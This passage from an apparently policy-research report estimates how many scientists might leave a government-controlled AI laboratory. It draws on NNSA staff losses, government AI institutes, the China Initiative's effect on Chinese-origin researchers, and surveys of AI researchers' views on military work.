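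NNSA probably lost more people to a voluntary program than to the firings. Under the "deferred resignation" offer, federal employees who agreed to quit stayed on paid leave for several months. According to NNSA's letter, 153 of its staff had asked to take the offer by February 20. That was about 8.5% of the roughly 1,800 federal employees it had in 2022, a larger share than the federal government normally loses in a year. NNSA was still deciding which requests to approve, so fewer may have left. The deadline for the first offer was February 12, the day before the firings, so the requests were not mainly a reaction to them.

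Neither event directly affected the scientists at the weapons laboratories. NNSA's federal staff oversee the work, while contractors employ the roughly 65,500 people who do it (Department of Energy, 2025). The laboratories had milder troubles of their own. Sandia cut about 400 of its nearly 17,000 jobs in 2025, after growing every year since 2011. Its new director, Laura McGill, said that 2% of employees had taken voluntary severance and that most of the losses were in support posts (Source NM, *Sandia Labs director*, 2025). She was cutting jobs to offset higher salary and overhead costs, and expected funding for weapons work to hold steady or rise. Departures like these can be attributed to state funding decisions only loosely.

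Federal science agencies lost staff in different ways. APS News (2026) reported that the federal workforce shrank by 10% in 2025 and that about half of the reduction came through the deferred resignation program. The program accounted for 63% of departures at NASA, but only about 80 of the more than 700 people who left the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had used it. Many departures from the National Institutes of Health were layoffs or exits outside the program.

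The best-measured damage was in the Energy Department's nuclear cleanup office. It lost 409 people in 2025, 312 of them through deferred resignation, according to the American Nuclear Society's *GAO*. Almost half of the 409 had held posts the office considered critical. The office had 856 employees left in 2026, so about a third of its staff had probably gone. The office responsible for cleanup at Los Alamos was among the worst hit. By the end of fiscal 2025, 62% of its posts were empty, according to the Santa Fe New Mexican's *DOGE resignation program led to high nuclear cleanup vacancies* (2026).

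It is harder to say how those departures affected the work. Government Executive (2026) reports that a fifth of the cleanup office's posts were vacant in 2023, and that in 2024, before the cuts, GAO linked understaffing there to delays, cost overruns and workplace accidents. The cuts surely worsened the shortage, but the known delays and accidents came before them. Some of the people who left would have done so within a few years anyway. A generous offer with a deadline prompts undecided people to leave sooner, as Bradbury's 1946 deadline for paid journeys home did.

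The courts reversed some of the dismissals. In March 2025 a federal judge held that the mass firings of probationary employees were unlawful, and the Energy Department told those it had fired that they would return to their old posts (Trznadel, 2025, *Rescission of Notification of Termination During Probationary/Trial Period*). Reinstatement could not restore the belief that a government job is safe. If stability is one of the main things that a public laboratory offers in place of high pay, losing it will hurt recruitment later, as people apply elsewhere.

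### Government AI institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, are small government bodies that test advanced AI models. Both need the same people as the frontier AI laboratories, so they are the closest existing test of whether AI researchers will take government jobs.

Governments pay top researchers far less than companies do. The standard US federal scale tops out just under $200,000 a year. The British institute has advertised senior technical posts at up to about £145,000, which is generous for the civil service. A researcher earning $2 million at a company would take a pay cut of at least 90% to move to the federal scale, and the most sought-after researchers earn far more than $2 million.

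Some researchers have joined the government institutes anyway. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, joined the British institute to lead its research. Paul Christiano, who had run alignment research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute. Both men had worked on AI safety for years, so a post that let them examine every company's models was unusually attractive to them. Their moves are weak evidence of how engineers who build products would react. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. Her exit is weak evidence about pay because it came weeks after a change of president, when such officials often leave.

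Salaries are only part of the American government's hiring problem. The Institute for Law & AI interviewed people in government, industry and universities, and concluded that CAISI and similar teams are typically small and overextended. Even the faster routes into federal employment routinely take three to six months. A Secret clearance takes several months more, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take over a year. Past drug use may rule people out, and conflict-of-interest rules may require researchers to sell their company shares. The institute was studying short-term hiring for emergencies. A permanent laboratory could wait longer for recruits, but it would face the same rules.

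Job security at these bodies also looked doubtful in 2025. *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) warned that plans to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST would deplete its AI institute and undo recent federal hiring. The Biden administration had recruited 250 AI practitioners by October 2024 and hoped to pass 500 within another year. Frazier's concern was reasonable, but he wrote at times as if all 497 were AI experts, when they also included people working on semiconductor subsidies. He was also writing about planned dismissals. NIST did lose more than 700 people that year, but it is unclear from that total how many worked on AI.

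### Staff who chose the work

Like the civilians who joined Los Alamos in 1943, everyone counted in the NNSA figures chose government-directed work, and the clearance rules kept foreign nationals out of weapons jobs. The staff of a seized AI company would not have been selected in these ways. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a significant portion of the AI experts in the United States are not citizens, so many of the staff might be unable to get a clearance.

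In an invented example, the state takes control of a company with 1,000 employees. Four hundred do not mind and leave at 7% a year, another 400 are uneasy and leave at 20%, and the remaining 200 either object strongly or cannot get a clearance and leave at 60%. The company loses 228 people in the first year, or about 23%. The weapons laboratories' turnover rates are a guide only to how many of the first group would leave.

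Turnover of around 7% is more plausible in a nationalized laboratory's tenth year, when most of the objectors would have left, than in its first.

Los Alamos went through a much smaller change of management in fiscal 2018, when a new contractor, Triad, took over. The government still owned the laboratory, and the mission and secrecy rules stayed the same, but departures spiked that year. Of these, 123 were cleanup staff whose jobs moved to another company, but Daly and colleagues also found a wave of early retirements, followed by a dip in later years. One of GAO's unnamed sites, which may well be Los Alamos, lost 11.2% of its staff in 2018. An AI company has few people close to retirement, so a takeover there would not cause a similar wave of retirements. But if changing the contractor at a laboratory the state already owned was enough to make people leave early, taking over a private company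 would probably drive out more.

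## The China Initiative and the departure of Chinese-origin scientists

A government can also lose scientists by treating them as suspects, even if it doesn't take over their laboratories. From November 2018 to February 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a program of investigations and prosecutions meant to stop the Chinese government from obtaining American trade secrets and technology. Like Qian Xuesen, who came under suspicion in 1950, many of the scientists it investigated were of Chinese origin, but they worked at universities on unclassified research. Most established scientists stayed in the country, although many wanted to avoid federal grants, and fewer Chinese students came. Critics say the program accelerated a flight of talent to China, but the evidence for this is weaker than the usual figures suggest.

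### What the government prosecuted

Prosecutors brought 77 cases, according to an MIT Technology Review tally cited in *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024). *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans* reports that about two dozen of the defendants were academic scientists, most of them of Chinese origin.

Some of the 77 cases concerned stolen trade secrets, but those against academics more often concerned what they had disclosed on forms. Scientists who apply for federal grants generally have to disclose other funding and foreign posts. If a professor omits an appointment at a Chinese university, prosecutors can charge a false statement and treat the grant as money obtained by fraud. The professor could then face prison even if no one alleged that a secret had reached China.

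Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, was the best-known defendant. Federal agents arrested him in January 2021, and prosecutors accused him of hiding Chinese affiliations from the Energy Department when he sought a grant. MIT paid for his defense. The case collapsed after Energy Department officials indicated that the form had not required those disclosures. Prosecutors dropped the charges in January 2022, after 371 days that Chen called a living hell (Samson, 2026, *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*). Chen stayed at MIT, so attrition figures would count him as retained, but he became reluctant to seek federal funding, and the government lost much of its claim on his work.

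Prosecutors also failed to convict Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee whom they accused of concealing ties to a Beijing university from NASA. The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 a judge acquitted him. The University of Tennessee had already dismissed him but later reinstated him.

The government did win some cases. In December 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with no Chinese ancestry, of lying about his part in a Chinese recruitment program. Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome* oversimplifies when it reports that most of the cases against scientists of Chinese descent ended in acquittals or hung juries, because some of the failed cases, including Chen's, never reached a jury.

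The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, investigated far more scientists than the Justice Department charged. In August 2018 its director, Francis Collins, wrote to universities about undisclosed foreign funding. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reports that by July 2021 the inquiries had involved at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and that 90% of the cases concerned money or activities in China. About one-ninth as many academics faced criminal charges. Some scientists lost their grants or jobs, and very few appeared in court, where a judge could have tested the evidence.

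The Justice Department ended the China Initiative on February 23, 2022, and replaced it with a broader strategy against hostile states. It said it ended the program because of "perceptions" that it treated Chinese Americans and residents of Chinese origin as disloyal, but did not concede that the cases had been biased. Funding agencies kept investigating scientists. Jane Wu, a neuroscientist at Northwestern University, died by suicide in July 2024 after a lengthy investigation, according to Samson.

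### Leaving the country

The usual figures for departures come from Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the crossfire*. They searched a database of more than 200 million papers for people with Chinese surnames who first published from an American institution and later from a foreign one. According to *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary of the results by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, 900 such scientists left in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021, and 19,955 left over the full twelve years. Departures increased by 75% after the China Initiative began.

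Steady growth could produce a 75% increase in departures without any effect from the China Initiative. Departures rose from 900 to 2,621 over eleven years, or about 10% a year. If they had grown at that constant rate, the yearly average for 2018–2021 would have been 76% above the average for 2010–2017, and the twelve-year total would have been about 19,500, close to what Xie and colleagues counted. Departures may still have sped up after 2018, but these totals are not good evidence that they did.

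Moves to China grew by about 11% a year before the China Initiative and 12% a year afterwards, based on yearly totals in the 2022 preprint of *Caught in the Crossfire* of 691 in 2014, 1,062 in 2018 and 1,490 in 2021. (The published version implies a higher 2021 figure, about 1,750 moves to mainland China and Hong Kong.) South China Morning Post's *At least 1,400 US-based ethnic Chinese scientists exited American institutions* quotes Yu Xie as saying that the United States had been "losing talent to China for a while and particularly after the China Initiative". The evidence for a long-running loss is much stronger than the evidence that it accelerated after the Initiative.

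Xie and colleagues had no comparison group, such as Indian scientists in the United States. They also counted how many Chinese-origin scientists left rather than the share who left, and the number who could leave was growing. Chinese students earned roughly 5,800 American doctorates in science and engineering in 2020, and in earlier years about 87% of such graduates planned to stay in the United States.

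Chinese recruitment and the pandemic could each explain the departures about as well as the China Initiative. China was spending heavily on research and offering returning scientists money and prestige, and the share of leavers who went there rose from 48% in 2010 to 67% in 2021. Moves to other countries also grew, from about 470 to 865, but much less than moves to China. The pandemic disrupted travel and visas in two of the three years after 2018. Publication delays make the timing even less certain, because a scientist whose first paper from Beijing appeared in 2019 might have accepted the job in 2017.

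Jia and colleagues found tentative evidence that the China Initiative led some scientists to leave the United States. After 2018, American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China became more likely to move abroad than those who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries, but few people in either group moved. The program probably drove some scientists out of the country, but the number was small compared with the long-term rise in departures.

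### Avoiding federal grants

A scientist can stop doing government-funded research without leaving the country or even changing offices. Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 faculty of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Worried about collaborating with China | 65% |
| Had considered leaving the United States | 61% |
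| Wanted to avoid federal grants (among those who had them) | 45% |
| Felt unwelcome | 35% |
| Wanted to contribute to American leadership in science | 89% |

The reasons scientists gave for avoiding grants closely match the Chen case. Of the 445 people who intended to avoid applying, 84% feared legal liability for a mistake on a form, and 65% worried that having Chinese collaborators would bring them under suspicion. A scientist who takes no federal money faces much less of both risks. Leaving the country would also remove them, but it would require a far greater sacrifice.

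The survey's respondents were volunteers, and worried people had more reason to answer. The survey also had no comparison group. In March 2025, about 75% of more than 1,600 researchers living in the United States told the journal Nature that they were considering leaving, according to RIETI's *China in Transition*. That poll covered people of all backgrounds and came after the new administration had begun cutting research. It suggests that a figure like 61% is a poor guide to how many people will leave. The 45% is a more believable forecast because skipping an application is easy, but nobody has shown how many of these people stopped applying.

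Jia and colleagues measured what happened to scientists' work, using a method called difference-in-differences. They took 35,140 senior life scientists in the United States who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014, and compared them with 78,086 who had published with foreigners elsewhere but not in China. They then calculated

*effect = (after − before) for scientists with Chinese collaborators − (after − before) for the others.*

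Comparing the two groups cancels out anything that affected both equally. Citations fell in both because newer papers have had less time to collect them. On a logarithmic scale, they fell by 0.96 for the scientists with Chinese collaborators and by 0.87 for the others. The difference of 0.09 is a relative loss of about 9%, or 10.5% after adjusting for earlier productivity and Asian ancestry. The number of papers in medicine and biology fell by only 2%.

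The pandemic might have harmed scientists with partners in China more than others, since China kept strict controls for longer. But the gap appeared in 2019, before the pandemic, and leaving out papers about COVID-19 made no difference. The timing is imperfect evidence, because papers from 2019 collected most of their citations during the pandemic. The losses were also larger in fields that depended more on NIH money or on Chinese collaborators, as one would expect if the investigations caused them.

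Citations can fall without a fall in quality. Flynn and colleagues found that scientists in China began citing American research less after 2016, relative to British research. Papers written with Chinese partners probably have many readers in China, so some of the measured decline may reflect a change in Chinese citing habits. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate a decline in the quality of the work from a decline in willingness to cite it.

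The effect was much broader than the investigations. Scientists at universities with publicly known cases did no worse than those elsewhere, and non-Asian scientists with Chinese collaborators lost about as many citations overall as Asian ones. However, Asian scientists lost more citations on NIH-funded papers. This fits the survey, although a shortage of grants could have the same result whether scientists stopped applying or reviewers rejected their applications.

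Twelve interviews suggest how the losses came about. Two scientists had lost NIH funding for several years, and one of them nearly closed his or her laboratory. Others felt they had to choose between American grants and Chinese partners, who had supplied them with equipment and graduate students. Several changed their research topics as a result, which *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) treats as a way of adapting.

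Applicants with Chinese partners have reason to expect less support even when they fill in every form correctly. *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration* (Furnas, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which American policymakers and scientists evaluated research proposals that were identical except that a key collaborator was in either China or Germany. Both groups gave less support to proposals with a collaborator in China and attached more conditions to them. Asian scientists did the same.

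A professor who wants to avoid the federal government can stop applying for its grants and keep the same job, but an employee of a nationalized laboratory would have to resign. Some scientists who would only stop applying for grants if they worked at a university might therefore leave a nationalized laboratory.

### Never coming

The largest effect measured against a proper comparison group is that fewer ethnically Chinese students chose American universities for their doctorates. Flynn and colleagues used public CVs to follow 129,223 people who began doctorates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics between 2008 and 2019. They identified ethnically Chinese students by name and compared them with everyone else, adjusting for the field, the year and the country of the earlier degree. From 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose an American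 university, a fall of about 15% from the 24% of the whole sample who went to one.

The decline was larger among the best-qualified students, at 5.7 points for those from the top tenth of universities. Flynn and colleagues estimate that roughly 5,760 fewer Chinese nationals started American doctorates between 2016 and 2019 than otherwise would have.

Chinese recruitment money is a poor explanation for the American loss, because the students did not become more likely to study in China. They became 2.2 percentage points more likely to choose another English-speaking country, enough to account for about three-fifths of the loss. The pandemic cannot explain the loss either, because the data end in 2019.

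Visa rules may explain some of the decline, but it began two years before the State Department shortened visas for Chinese students in sensitive fields in 2018, and Flynn and colleagues cite research that found no increase in visa refusals. They also found effects among ethnically Chinese people from other countries, who would not be covered by rules about Chinese nationals, and larger declines in Republican-leaning states. They conclude that students were reacting to perceived hostility.

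The early start counts against the China Initiative as the cause, because the program began in November 2018, after most of the students in the sample had enrolled. It also counts slightly against the hostility explanation, because students who started in the autumn of 2016 had mostly applied the previous winter, when Donald Trump was one of many candidates for the Republican nomination. The gap had widened to five points by 2018, which fits growing hostility better. The program may well have made matters worse, but this design cannot separate its effect from those of the tariffs, speeches and visa rules of the same years.

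Most students who came still stayed. Among 50,890 graduates of American universities, 85% took their first job in the United States, and after 2016 ethnically Chinese graduates became 3.6 percentage points less likely to do so than others. That is about 4% of the average rate, a much smaller relative drop than the fall in enrollment. Leaving a country after five years of study, with friends and job offers there, is harder than choosing a different one at 22.

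Flynn and colleagues also report that ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States became 10% more likely to "exit", by which they mean stop publishing. Some may have left the country, while others joined companies that publish little.

### Chinese-origin AI researchers

Most top Chinese-origin AI researchers have stayed in the United States. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang 2025), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, followed 100 people who had earned their first degrees in China, worked at American institutions in 2019, and had papers at that year's NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten worked in China, and three worked in other countries. That is an average loss of about 2.3% a year, over a period that included most of the China Initiative and all of the pandemic.

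Sheehan called the result "honestly quite surprising" in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. It is even more surprising because the survey by Xie and colleagues found computer science and engineering faculty among the most fearful and the most likely to avoid federal grants. The two groups are different, and a sample of 100 has a margin of error of several percentage points. Still, the gap between the 61% who had thought of leaving and the 13% who left is a good reason to be cautious about stated preferences.

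Pay and the type of employer probably explain much of why they stayed. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for American companies, and many had moved there from universities during the six years. Company researchers earn more than university researchers, have more compute and rarely fill in federal grant forms. Researchers who wanted to escape official suspicion could therefore move to a company instead of emigrating.

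If the government took over a laboratory, its staff would lose that escape. The 87% figure describes people who could choose among American employers, almost none of which required a security clearance. It suggests that Chinese-origin staff would try to stay in the country after a takeover, but it is poor evidence that they would stay at the laboratory.

The few who return to China can matter a great deal. Two of the ten returnees founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms, and five became professors at top Chinese universities. The most prominent is Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI in China in 2023. The company has raised more than a billion dollars, and its Kimi models are among the best open-weight models. Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision researcher, left the University of California, Los Angeles, for Beijing in 2020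 and now runs an AI institute there. Neither man's return is evidence about the China Initiative's effects, because people also go home to start companies or to be near their families.

Data on the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek give a very different impression from the Carnegie sample. The Hoover Institution traced 271 DeepSeek researchers and found that the 80 with some American affiliation were the most cited group. Most of those 80 are now in China, including most of the 13 who had spent at least five years in the United States. The figures show that a small outflow, or a few years of American training, can give a rival some of its strongest researchers. They cannot measure the stay rate, since anyone who works for a Chinese company is likely to be in China.

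Arrivals are harder to assess than departures. The Paulson Institute, a research group in Chicago, sampled authors at NeurIPS in 2019 and 2022. The table combines figures from those samples, as reported by Sheehan and Zhuang and by KrASIA.

| Share | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors who were of Chinese origin | 29% | Nearly half |
| Authors at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| Authors at US institutions | 59% | 42% |
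| US-based authors with a first degree from China | 27% | 38% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives the share of all sampled authors who were Chinese-origin researchers in the United States, which was about 16% in both years. Nearly all the growth in Chinese-origin authors took place in China, so the proportion of them working in the United States fell from 56% to about a third.

American hostility is one possible reason for that fall. China's universities and AI companies had also improved so much that a talented graduate no longer needed to move abroad to do leading research. The samples cannot separate these two explanations, and the pandemic had closed China's borders in the years just before the second sample.

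### The case for the program, and attempts to revive it

Defenders of the China Initiative are right that the theft was real. *‘Lack of moral character’* (Razdan, 2026) reports that Yu Zhou and Li Chen, who had stolen trade secrets from Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio, lost their American citizenship this spring. Flynn and colleagues criticize the program's effects but also acknowledge significant Chinese corporate espionage. *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026) cites a September 2025 House committee report on the Defense Department's failures to protect the research it pays for. Prosecutors are also still pursuing cases, as the US Department of Justice's *Two Men Sentenced for Acting as Agents of the People’s Republic* (2026) illustrates.

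Supporters can also argue that convictions are a poor measure of the program's success, because spying is hard to prove in open court, an undisclosed foreign post may be the only visible sign of it, and a prosecution may deter others. These arguments are plausible, but they make the program almost impossible to evaluate, since its defenders could count any drop in contact with China as a success.

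Critics mostly accept that the danger is real but object to how the initiative was targeted. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* accepts that intellectual property and recruitment programs need watching, but warns against "securitization without calibration" and prefers targeted protection. John Yang of Asian Americans Advancing Justice similarly asked Congress to distinguish targeted enforcement from ethnic profiling. The critics have the better argument about the academic cases, because charging professors over grant forms was a very indirect way to catch thieves and frightened many people who had stolen nothing.

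Some of the most serious known thefts did not require a scientist. In August 2026 the Justice Department said that Chinese hackers had broken into three Energy Department laboratories and the NIH in September 2024, according to The Indian Express' *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate*. China's embassy said it opposes all cyberattacks. Stricter disclosure rules for professors would not have stopped those intrusions.

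In September 2025, the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package with instructions to restore the China Initiative's policies, which Representative Tom Cole defended as necessary against technology theft. Lawmakers removed the instructions in January 2026, after 82 groups had backed a letter opposing them. In an account of the dispute, Samson writes that the program accelerated talent loss, citing a rise from 900 departures in 2010 to more than 2,600 in 2021, but that comparison starts eight years before the program began.

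Lawyers say that the government has revived much of the China Initiative. *‘China Initiative 2.0’* (Seth, 2026) reported in June that immigration lawyers and activists saw more targeting of Chinese scientists under the Trump administration. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who had defended Gang Chen, was one of those who saw an increase. According to NextShark's *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*, another lawyer, Clay Zhu, said that officials now preferred civil enforcement, which attracts less attention than criminal trials.

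Criminal cases have continued. In November 2025, agents arrested Youhuang Xiang, a research scholar at Indiana University, accusing him of smuggling E. coli samples and concealing his membership in the Chinese Communist Party. He spent four months in detention, pleaded guilty in April and was deported.

Both lawyers represent people under investigation, so they see the worst cases, and neither gave a total. Fisher said most of the new investigations had not led to charges. If so, a count of prosecutions, like the 77 from the original program, would miss most of these investigations, and researchers would have to look for their effect in grant applications and student enrollment.

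## Surveys of AI researchers about military and government work

Three surveys between 2019 and 2021 asked AI researchers and software engineers about work for the US military. Most respondents accepted some kinds of military work, but many objected to weapons. All three surveys predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and, by years, the disputes of 2026. Their published results do not show what respondents would do if the government took over their employer.

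The surveys followed a 2018 protest by Google employees against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) surveyed company employees for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*, by the nonprofit research institute RAND, covers software engineers at technology companies and defense contractors. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed machine-learning researchers in many countries.

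| Survey | Who answered | Fieldwork | Replies | Subject of the main questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Authors of papers at two leading machine-learning conferences | September–October 2019 | 524 of 3,030 (17%) | Trust in institutions, and other researchers' work on three military uses of AI |
| Aiken and colleagues | People with AI skills at US AI companies | March–May 2020 | 160 of about 4,000 (4%) | Working on an AI project with Pentagon funding |
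| RAND | Software engineers and other technical staff | December 2020–April 2021 | 1,178 (1.1%) | Comfort with a range of military uses of AI |

### Pentagon-funded projects

Aiken and colleagues asked people how they generally felt about working on an AI project under a Pentagon grant or contract. Of the 140 who answered, 38% were positive, 39% neutral and 24% negative, FedScoop reported. According to a CSET summary, 7% were extremely negative, which is about six people, because only 90 respondents were given a five-point scale that included that option.

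The purpose of a project made a large difference. In an experiment, 118 people each read one of five descriptions of a contract that their employer might bid for. When the project would predict extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 86% (18 of 21) were willing to work on it. When it would give American soldiers augmented-reality headsets to make them more effective in battle, 42% (8 of 19) were willing. These groups were tiny, but average willingness was significantly higher for humanitarian projects than for battlefield ones. A system for choosing targets would probably have put off more people than headsets, which are fairly mild battlefield technology.

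Asked in an open question for the most convincing reason to refuse Pentagon work, 59% of respondents mentioned harm, with examples that included autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The next most common answers were about constraints on research, such as limits on publishing, bureaucracy and losing control over a project's direction.

People who already disliked Pentagon work worried mainly about how the military would use the results. Those who liked it were more likely to mind security clearances and underfunded projects, which only one of the 17 people in the negative group selected. A takeover that required clearances would therefore add a burden that matters most to people who otherwise view the government favorably.

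The main attractions were interesting problems and access to unusual resources, such as data and computing power. Both would have appealed to a typical company engineer in 2020. Staff at a frontier AI laboratory already have both, so a government owner would have less to offer them unless it supplied much more computing power.

A foreign threat might not win over many objectors. Among people with a positive view, 40% said a greater threat from foreign adversaries would make them more willing to do Pentagon work. Only 9% of those with a negative view, about three of 33 people, said the same. If the government took over a laboratory in an emergency, the danger might make supporters more committed without changing most objectors' minds.

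Very few respondents expected to resign. Aiken and colleagues asked what they would do if their employer bid for the contract they had just read about. The most common answers were to express interest in joining the project (36%), do nothing (24%) and avoid working on it (20%). Resigning or threatening to resign was among the least common answers.

Respondents who had worked on Pentagon projects were more positive about them, but this is weak evidence that the experience changed their minds. Only 27% of respondents had worked directly on one, and anyone who strongly disliked the military could have avoided such jobs. Aiken told FedScoop that the link between knowing about the Pentagon and being willing to work with it was not causal.

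### Engineers in Silicon Valley and the defense industry

The Pentagon paid for RAND's survey because it feared it was losing access to the best engineers. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies* describes a plan to collect answers from 3,000 software engineers and 1,000 people in the defense and aerospace industry. RAND got 1,178 responses, or 29% of the target. The response rate was 1.1%, so RAND must have invited more than 100,000 people. Engineers hostile to the Pentagon may have been less likely to reply if they knew it was paying for the survey.

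RAND compared employees of large Silicon Valley companies, graduates of top-ranked computer science departments, and engineers at defense contractors. It wanted to see whether the objections of Silicon Valley staff were unusual or shared by other engineers.

The three groups had similar views of foreign threats despite their very different backgrounds. More than 75% of each considered Russia and China serious threats, and nearly 90% of all participants thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies, according to ExecutiveGov (2022). Almost 20% of the contractors' engineers had served in the armed forces, compared with less than 2% of the Silicon Valley respondents.

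Respondents objected mainly to lethal uses of AI. About a third of those at three Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with such uses, according to the summary of RAND's findings in UNDEF's *La inteligencia artificial (IA) es clave para el ejército de EEUU*. A later comparison by CSET reports that 71% of all respondents were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. Respondents were overwhelmingly comfortable with protective and non-battlefield uses, including disaster relief, supply chains and intercepting unmanned weapons.

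The same comparison points out that RAND asked about comfort while CSET asked about willingness, and treats willingness as a measure of behavior. That goes too far, because saying that one would work on an imaginary contract is still only a stated preference. (The comparison also dates CSET's survey to 2019 and gives it 164 replies and a 1.4% response rate. The 2020 report describes the fieldwork in detail and is the safer source.)

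The surveys seem to differ on how staff see their present employers, which matters because a takeover would replace the management. More than three-quarters of the CSET respondents who answered the question trusted their employer to develop AI in the public's interest, while only a minority trusted the US government or military to do so. RAND found that technology workers had little trust in leaders, even their own. Both findings can be true, since people may approve of a company but distrust the executives who run it. A government would lose less goodwill by replacing those executives than by changing what the company does.

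### Machine-learning researchers and lethal weapons

Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or the International Conference on Machine Learning, a group closer to the research that frontier laboratories do. They asked how much respondents trusted various organizations to shape advanced AI in the public's interest, on a scale from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Researchers working in the United States gave the US military an average of 0.73, while the American public gave it 1.56 in a 2018 survey. Scientific associations independent of governments scored above 2.

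Zhang and colleagues asked respondents whether they supported or opposed other researchers in their country working on a given use of AI. As in the other surveys, respondents' opposition to military work depended heavily on its purpose.

| Military or intelligence use | Strongly opposed |
|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human decision | 58% |
| Surveillance tools for intelligence agencies | 20% |
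| Military logistics | 6% |

Respondents who opposed one of these uses said what they would do if their own organization took it on. Among opponents of lethal autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid working on the project, and 42% said they would resign or threaten to resign. The latter group made up 31% of all the researchers who answered about such weapons, a far higher share than the CSET results suggest.

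The 31% is a poor guide to how many researchers would actually resign. The answer combined resigning with threatening to resign (exit and voice, in Hirschman's terms), so it included researchers who meant to threaten and then stay. The question also concerned lethal autonomous weapons, the most objectionable project researchers were asked about, whereas the CSET respondents had read about weather forecasts, office software and headsets. Academics were more likely to reply than researchers in companies, and a professor whose university was unlikely ever to build such a weapon could promise to resign without putting their job at risk.

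Secrecy might bother these researchers as much as military use. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 84% said that scientists must always share a high-level description of their methods, which classified research would often make impossible. However, 59% agreed that institutions should review potentially harmful work before publication, so most accepted some restrictions. Frontier AI companies already keep many of their methods secret, and people who cannot accept that probably work elsewhere.

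### The lack of newer surveys

There appears to be no public survey from 2025 or 2026 on whether AI researchers, or staff at frontier laboratories, would work for the government. A laboratory may have polled its own employees privately.

Recent surveys have covered groups other than AI researchers. In February 2026 the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 American adults, and 79% said that a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force, according to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of people on the government's side, which closed on July 15, 2026. Azoulay and colleagues asked young biomedical scientists about leaving the country.

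More than 1,200 AI employees have also signed a statement asking the US government to help pace AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and at least one employee left OpenAI over its Pentagon deal (Fortune, 2026). The number of signatures doesn't show what other employees think or whether the signers would leave.

Researchers' opinions could have moved in either direction since 2021. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 may have made military work more acceptable to engineers, while the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic may have made them warier of the government. The surveys were also done before AI researchers could expect pay packages worth many millions of dollars, and before the government was seriously considering a stake in their employers.

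### What the answers would mean for a laboratory of 1,000

A laboratory with 1,000 employees who answered as CSET's sample did would lose 70 people after a takeover if only those with extremely negative views left, and 240 if everyone with a negative view left.

Neither figure is a forecast of what researchers would do in a takeover, partly because the question was about a project. An employee who dislikes one Pentagon contract can often work on something else at the same company, and many would hardly notice the contract, since only 17% of CSET's respondents said they always knew who funded their projects. A takeover would change the employer, and the new secrecy rules and any pay cut would affect even people who had no opinion about military contracts.

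CSET's respondents were also quite unlike the staff of a frontier laboratory. Aiken and colleagues looked for people who listed at least one of seven AI-related skills on LinkedIn and worked at AI companies in six metropolitan areas. Most respondents (62%) worked at companies with more than 10,000 employees. In the pilot surveys, 19% of respondents said their job did not involve AI research or development.

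The small sample makes both figures imprecise, even as estimates of opinion. The 95% confidence interval is about 30 to 140 for the 70 and about 170 to 310 for the 240.

Those ranges depend on the people who replied being typical, which is a much bigger assumption. Only 4% of the people CSET contacted replied. If the other 96% were half as likely to have a negative view, the true share would be about 12%, or 125 people at the laboratory. If they were twice as likely, it would be about 470 people. Aiken and colleagues left any mention of defense and national security out of some invitations, which made no discernible difference to the response rate. This is mildly reassuring, but they acknowledge that they cannot know whether the people who didn't reply had different opinions.

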